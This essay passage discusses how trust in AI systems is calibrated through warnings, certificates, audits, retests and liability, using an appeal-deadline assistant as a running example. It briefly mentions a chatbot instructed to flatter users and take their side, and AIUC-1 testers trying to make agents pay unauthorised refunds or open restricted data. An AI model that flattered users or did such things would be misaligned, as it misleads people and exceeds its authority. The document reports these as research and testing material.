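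The two warnings also left people with different tasks. Someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for a policy can look for the other side of each argument, but someone who knows that a chatbot flatters its users still has to work out whether they behaved badly towards a friend, and may have consulted no one else. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy works through the feeling of being understood, which a warning aimed at people's reasoning doesn't change.

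The experiments differed in subject, model and measures, so comparing them can't prove which difference matters. The flattering chatbot had instructions to take the user's side, so a simple direct test would be to quote those instructions on the banner for one group and show the vaguer warning to another.

For the deadline assistant, the warning "AI can make mistakes" is like the AI label, because most users already know it. If all 12 errors in the office's test concerned last year's forms, the office could show this message whenever somebody asks about one: "This is a question about last year's form. In our test, 12 of 30 answers to such questions were wrong. Check the date on the form's own page." Users would then learn something new about the answer on the screen and what to do about it.

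### Stated and experienced accuracy

People's trust in a certified system also depends on what they see it do. In 2019, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach published experiments in which people made predictions with help from a machine-learning model. Participants' trust depended on both the accuracy the researchers stated and the accuracy participants observed, and the observed accuracy could change how much the stated accuracy mattered.

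Later studies also found that experience has a strong effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people used an AI tool less after they saw it make more errors. Whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference, although a failure on an easy task might seem more alarming.

In the robo-adviser study, one investment result, which was partly luck, affected people's trust more than a mathematical guarantee did. After people had invested, Tausch and colleagues told half of them that the adviser had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. They said market conditions were part of the reason. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, while neither the certificate nor the proof had made any detectable difference.

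OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consulting firm's summary of academic research, describes an experiment that varied whether an AI system had a certificate and how good the system was. The 644 participants used AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, people with a certified system trusted it about 11% more and were less watchful. Afterwards, participants' trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and a bad system disappointed people more if it had a certificate. When the system was unreliable, the certificate made people more likely to follow its correct advice. A certificate should also help people reject wrong advice, but the summary gives no figure for how often they followed it.

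It is often reasonable to judge an assistant from experience, but most users have very little. If the woman with the appeal gets one wrong date, she may decide that the assistant is useless. Adding her error to the office's test results gives 13 errors in 601 answers, which is still about 2%. She would have better reason to stop using the assistant if the test left out her kind of question, and the notice should help her judge whether it did.

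Good experiences can mislead too. Someone who asks for five dates from an assistant that gets 10% of dates wrong has a 59% chance of seeing no errors. If she does get a wrong date, she may not find out for months. Erlei's participants had much better conditions for learning, because they made 30 decisions and saw the result immediately after each. Without disclosure, they still overestimated the number of bad systems in the best pool and underestimated it in the other two, and their estimates hardly improved.

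A certificate matters most to people who have not yet used a system and to those who will never use it enough to judge it. For regular users, it has to match what they see. A charity adviser who asks 200 questions a year and finds 15 wrong dates will stop believing a certified error rate of 2 in every 100. She will be right to, because an assistant with that error rate would almost never make so many mistakes. If the office gives her a way to report the mistakes, it will learn that its certificate may be out of date.

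### Testing the office's notice

The office can find out whether its notice calibrates trust, but it needs a bad assistant as well as a good one. It could use an old version that gets 20% of dates wrong, and give people invented appeals so that nobody misses a real deadline. It would then assign them at random to four groups:

| | No notice | Notice with that version's own results |
|---|---|---|
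| Current version, 2% wrong | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Old version, 20% wrong | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Participants would choose whether to use the date as it stands, check it or ring the office. They should earn a bonus for saving time and lose much more for a wrong date, because people may behave differently when a loss is only imagined. A good notice would lead more people in group 2 than in group 1 to use the assistant and check the date, and more people in group 4 than in group 3 to ring. The office would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point change in the gap between the two versions.

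Testing only the current version would be cheaper but could mislead the office. If people used the assistant more after reading the notice, the office might count that as a success, even though the same notice might also have increased their use of the old version.

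## Who issues certificates and what keeps them honest

The woman with the appeal can't check that the office really asked 600 questions, or that it counted the wrong dates fairly. Most readers of certificates can't check such things either, so they depend on the issuer to get them right. A careless issuer with a good name can do more harm than an unknown one, because seals have the most influence on people who trust the issuer.

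### Four kinds of issuer

| Issuer | Access to the system | Incentives | If the certificate is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, or the organisation that runs the system | Everything, including failed tests | Gains from a good result | Regulators may act on false claims, and customers may leave or sue |
| Auditor paid by the developer | Whatever the contract allows | Wants the developer to hire it again | May lose its reputation or accreditation |
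| Public body | Whatever the law lets it demand | Earns no fee from a pass, but may lack experts or face political pressure | Answers to courts, legislators and the press |
| Consumer or academic group | Usually only what the public can use | Needs attention and funding, which can favour striking results | Others can repeat the test and criticise it |

The issuers with the most access also tend to have the most to gain from a good result. Epic knew its sepsis model better than anyone, but researchers at a hospital were the ones who showed that it missed two-thirds of cases. Outsiders tend to have less to gain but also less access. In the voting study, researchers with no stake in Claude's score had to defend themselves against the complaint that they had tested the wrong interface.

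The office with the deadline assistant is a public body, but for this purpose it belongs in the first row because it runs the assistant, saves on phone staff if people use it, and a bad result would embarrass it.

Hiring an outside auditor solves only part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that developers who choose their own auditors will look for lenient ones, so competition between auditors lowers standards. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies that issued securities paid them for the ratings.

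Underwriters Laboratories is widely trusted even though manufacturers pay it to test their electrical goods. Weil argues that this works because the people who buy a kettle are usually the ones it might injure, so they want honest tests. That isn't true of the deadline assistant, because the office buys it but the woman pays the 400 euros if it is wrong.

### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

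Online privacy seals show what can happen when a certificate is easy to get. In the 2000s TRUSTe was the best-known issuer, and Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. Edelman compared about half a million popular websites with and without seals in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). He counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed automated tests for junk mail, spyware and scams run by a company called SiteAdvisor.

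| Websites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 50 of 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 13,148 of 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, a stricter rival | 3 of 287 | 1.0% |

A cautious user who stuck to sites with TRUSTe's seal would have been more than twice as likely to land on an untrustworthy one. Edelman explains this by adverse selection, in which the people keenest to accept an offer are the ones it suits least. A seal is good news about a site only if

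P( seal | trustworthy ) > P( seal | untrustworthy )

In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. An untrustworthy site gains more from a seal than a site people already trust, so if both can get one easily, untrustworthy sites will be more likely to apply.

TRUSTe had little reason to make its seal harder to get, because it charged sites up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from those it refused. It relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. It had reportedly revoked two seals in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a member to change anything.

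Edelman suggests that users are slow to learn to ignore the seal, so later members benefit from the first members' good reputation. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 turned out to be untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. He judged all the sites by their recent behaviour because he had no record of how they behaved at the time.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful site had to change something first. It is also fair to object that TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict junk mail or bundled spyware, so some of the 50 sites may have met the seal's standard. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. If so, the seal had a relevance problem as well as an enforcement problem. The BBBOnLine result rests on only three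 bad sites. The 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 3.0%, so BBBOnLine's members may have been no better than average.

Later evidence about TRUSTe's checks supports Edelman. In 2014 the FTC alleged that, between 2006 and January 2013, the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised.

### Privacy labels that developers wrote themselves

In December 2020 Apple began requiring developers to fill in a privacy label for each app, showing what data it collects and why. Simon Koch and colleagues tested these labels in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022). They ran 1,687 apps from the German App Store without interacting with them and recorded what each one sent over the internet. At least 276, or 16%, sent data that their labels didn't declare. The true share is probably higher, since many apps send more once someone starts using them.

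Google's app store has similar labels. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular apps with their privacy policies and found discrepancies for nearly 80% of the apps. This is weaker evidence about what the apps do, because the developer supplies both documents and either could be wrong.

Such errors can be honest mistakes. In a study published in 2022, Tianshi Li and colleagues watched 12 developers fill in Apple's labels for their own apps. The developers misread definitions and were unsure what code from other companies did. Some declared too little and others too much. The office could make the same kind of mistake if it certified its assistant without knowing that the supplier had changed the language model.

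TRUSTe's seal and Apple's labels failed for different reasons. TRUSTe had rules and an application process but little reason to reject applicants. Apple's labels had no selection problem, because every developer had to fill one in, but Koch and colleagues concluded that nobody checked the answers before an app went on sale.

### What gets reported about AI

Usually only one party reports an AI model's result on a given benchmark, so there is no second result to compare it with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. That party was sometimes an outside tester, so the share reported only by the model's developer is lower than 98.2%.

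When more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). This doesn't show that anyone cheated, as the threshold ignores chance variation and the organisations may have used different settings. Readers usually can't find out which explanation is right, because 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the model's temperature setting.

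For 180 combinations that both developers and outside testers had tested, the outside testers supplied an average of 16.6% of those details and the developers supplied none. The project's website explains such gaps in plain language for readers without technical training, for example by stating that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

There is even less outside evidence about agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, searched for public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. They found nothing about third-party testing for 23 of them and found documented tests for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The developers of 25 agents had published no internal safety results. Some unpublished tests may exist. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry and received substantive replies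 about four of the 30 entries.

Some companies offered certificates about something other than behaviour. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, listed several security and privacy certifications. It also reported that a security firm had tried to break into its system, but published no method or results. A customer could learn from this that HubSpot takes security seriously, but not how often its agents do the wrong thing.

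### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched a certificate called AIUC-1 in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. Its distinctive feature is that testers attack the working AI agent. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to an international financial regulator, gives the example of a tester trying to make an agent pay an unauthorised refund, open restricted data or take decisions outside its role.

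The certificate lasts 12 months, with new tests every quarter. The work is divided like this:

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the standard | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Approve auditors | AIUC |
| Choose which agent to certify, and which approved auditor to use | The company selling the agent |
| Review the agent's code, settings and logs | The auditor |
| Attack the agent with thousands of test scenarios | AIUC |
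| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Sell insurance for certified agents | AIUC, with a partner insurer |

The company that sells an agent pays for its certification and may also help write the rules. UiPath, which sells business automation software, announced that its agents had passed certification and that it was a founding technical contributor to the standard.

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Zeltser, compares this arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies. It cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step because one company, AIUC, writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. A strict test would lose AIUC both certification fees and insurance customers.

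AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, since they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue more generally in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers profit by measuring risk accurately. They point out that American insurers set up the institute that publishes crash-test ratings for cars.

The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a security vendor's guide that cites media reports, AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. A partner pays the claims, while AIUC earns a commission that may shrink if losses are high. To use invented figures, suppose that passing a doubtful agent would bring AIUC 20,000 dollars in fees and commission but add 50,000 dollars to expected claims. A company that paid the claims itself would lose 30,000 dollars by passing the agent.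 If AIUC bore only a tenth of the claims, through a lower commission, it would gain 15,000 dollars. AIUC's real share isn't public, but the founders' argument works only if that share is large. A company can also get the certificate without buying insurance, in which case AIUC risks its reputation but no losses from claims.

None of this shows that AIUC-1's tests are poor. Unlike most other certificates for AI companies, they examine how an agent behaves, and auditors see code and logs that the public can't. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that AICPA, the American accountants' body, has since joined the effort. A business buyer can ask for the full audit report. Zeltser advises checking which agent, tools and model versions it covers, and asking for the latest quarterly results.

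A member of the public is unlikely to see any of that. Certified companies also get a badge, and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's guide, suggests putting it in a website's footer. If the deadline assistant had a badge, the woman would learn that it had passed some kind of assessment, but not how often it gives a wrong date.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some developers disclose how accurate their systems are, though mostly to other organisations. Under Articles 13 and 15, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets public benefits, must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The provider must also explain there how it measured accuracy and which foreseeable circumstances could change it. Where appropriate, it must describe how the system performs for particular groups of people.

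These instructions go to the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. An employer would get the accuracy figures for its hiring software, while applicants would be entitled to know that the employer was using it on them. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

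For most of the listed uses, the provider also assesses its own system, without an outside body. The accuracy figure will then be much like an app's privacy label, except that authorities can fine a provider that breaks the rules.

The deadline assistant probably isn't high-risk, because it gives information but doesn't make decisions. The Act entitles the woman to know that she is dealing with AI, but the office chooses whether to publish an error rate.

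American efforts concentrate on the largest developers. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement is part of a voluntary White House accord that the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An audit of internal controls can show whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but it won't measure a product's error rate. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, the arrangement that Weil criticises.

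A bill before Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would require such developers to use auditors licensed by the government. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five certifying bodies. Weil doubts that licensing is enough, because a government that could reliably spot a lenient auditor would have the expertise to do much of the auditing itself. He would make developers carry liability insurance, so that the insurer judging the risk also pays for misjudging it. He accepts that this wouldn't work for the worst catastrophes, which no insurer could afford to cover.

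### Publishing the test log

The office could publish all 600 questions, the assistant's answers and the official dates, after removing personal details. The woman won't read them, but a journalist or a charity adviser might, and if either finds a mistake, they can warn everyone else.

Suppose the assistant gave 60 wrong dates and the office marked 48 of them as right. Someone who checked 30 of the 588 "right" answers against the calendar would have a 93% chance of finding at least one of those 48. They couldn't tell from the log whether the office had quietly left out some questions, so the office should also announce in advance how it will choose the questions.

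The evidence for publishing logs is indirect. Reuel and colleagues showed that organisations disagreed, but missing details often make it impossible to work out why. Publishing a log also reveals the questions to the supplier, so the next test needs new ones.

### Random retests

The best evidence for any of these safeguards comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment that instead assigned some factories a random auditor and paid that auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of these auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate readings.

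Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories began to pollute less. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much the retests would have achieved without the new way of paying auditors. Smoke is also easier to measure than many kinds of AI behaviour, though some AI errors, such as a wrong date, are easier to check than smoke.

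An outside body could retest the deadline assistant with just 100 new questions, at a time of its own choosing, and investigate if it found 6 or more errors. If the true error rate were 8% instead of the 2% the office published, the retest would lead to an investigation about 82% of the time. If the rate really were 2%, it would lead to a needless investigation only about 1.5% of the time. Marking the answers would take a little over three hours at two minutes each.

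An issuer may skip retests, as TRUSTe skipped reviews. It should therefore publish the date and result of each retest, so that people can see when one is missing.

### Making the issuer pay for mistakes

TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the FTC's charges, or less than $200 for each review it skipped. Consumer groups called this far too low. According to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*, the agency replied that the sum was a significant portion of what clients had paid for those reviews. But an issuer that returns only part of its fees can still profit from skipping the work, even if it is certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught is only one in five, the penalty must be more than five times the gain to make cheating unprofitable on average.

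Issuers don't usually accept liability voluntarily. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine's disclaimed responsibility for its listings. Edelman proposed that certifiers should be liable if they fail to take reasonable care, but noted that similar claims against rating agencies and financial auditors had produced mixed results.

Organisations that run a chatbot may already be liable for what it tells people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answers. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, which few people would go to court for.

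The office could remove the need for a court by promising to accept a late appeal from anyone whose saved conversation shows a wrong date. At 10,000 such questions a year and a 2% error rate, it could face 200 claims and lose 80,000 euros in penalties. If the error rate were 8%, the loss would be 320,000 euros, so the office would have good reason to find out the true rate. People would also have less reason to check their dates, but they would no longer bear the cost of an error.

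### A public list of withdrawn certificates

A certificate that has expired or names an old version still misleads anyone who doesn't notice the date or version. A public list of withdrawals, with reasons, would let people look up a badge before relying on it. It would also expose an issuer that never withdraws anything. TRUSTe's two revocations in ten years were a warning sign. Mindgard found no published procedure for handling an agent that fails one of AIUC-1's quarterly tests.

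Experience with website certificates suggests that few people would check whether an AI's certificate had been revoked. Yabing Liu and colleagues (2015) found that 8% of the certificates in use on secure websites had been revoked. Browsers could have checked for this automatically in a fraction of a second, but they often didn't, and none of the mobile browsers in the study ever did. Someone asking an AI about an appeal deadline is even less likely to search a register first.

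The list should therefore control the notice. The office's page could fetch the certificate from the issuer each time it loads, so that this message immediately replaces a withdrawn certificate: "We have withdrawn our test result for this assistant. Please check every date." Screenshots and leaflets can't update, so the best the office can do is print the test date and a link to the current result on them.
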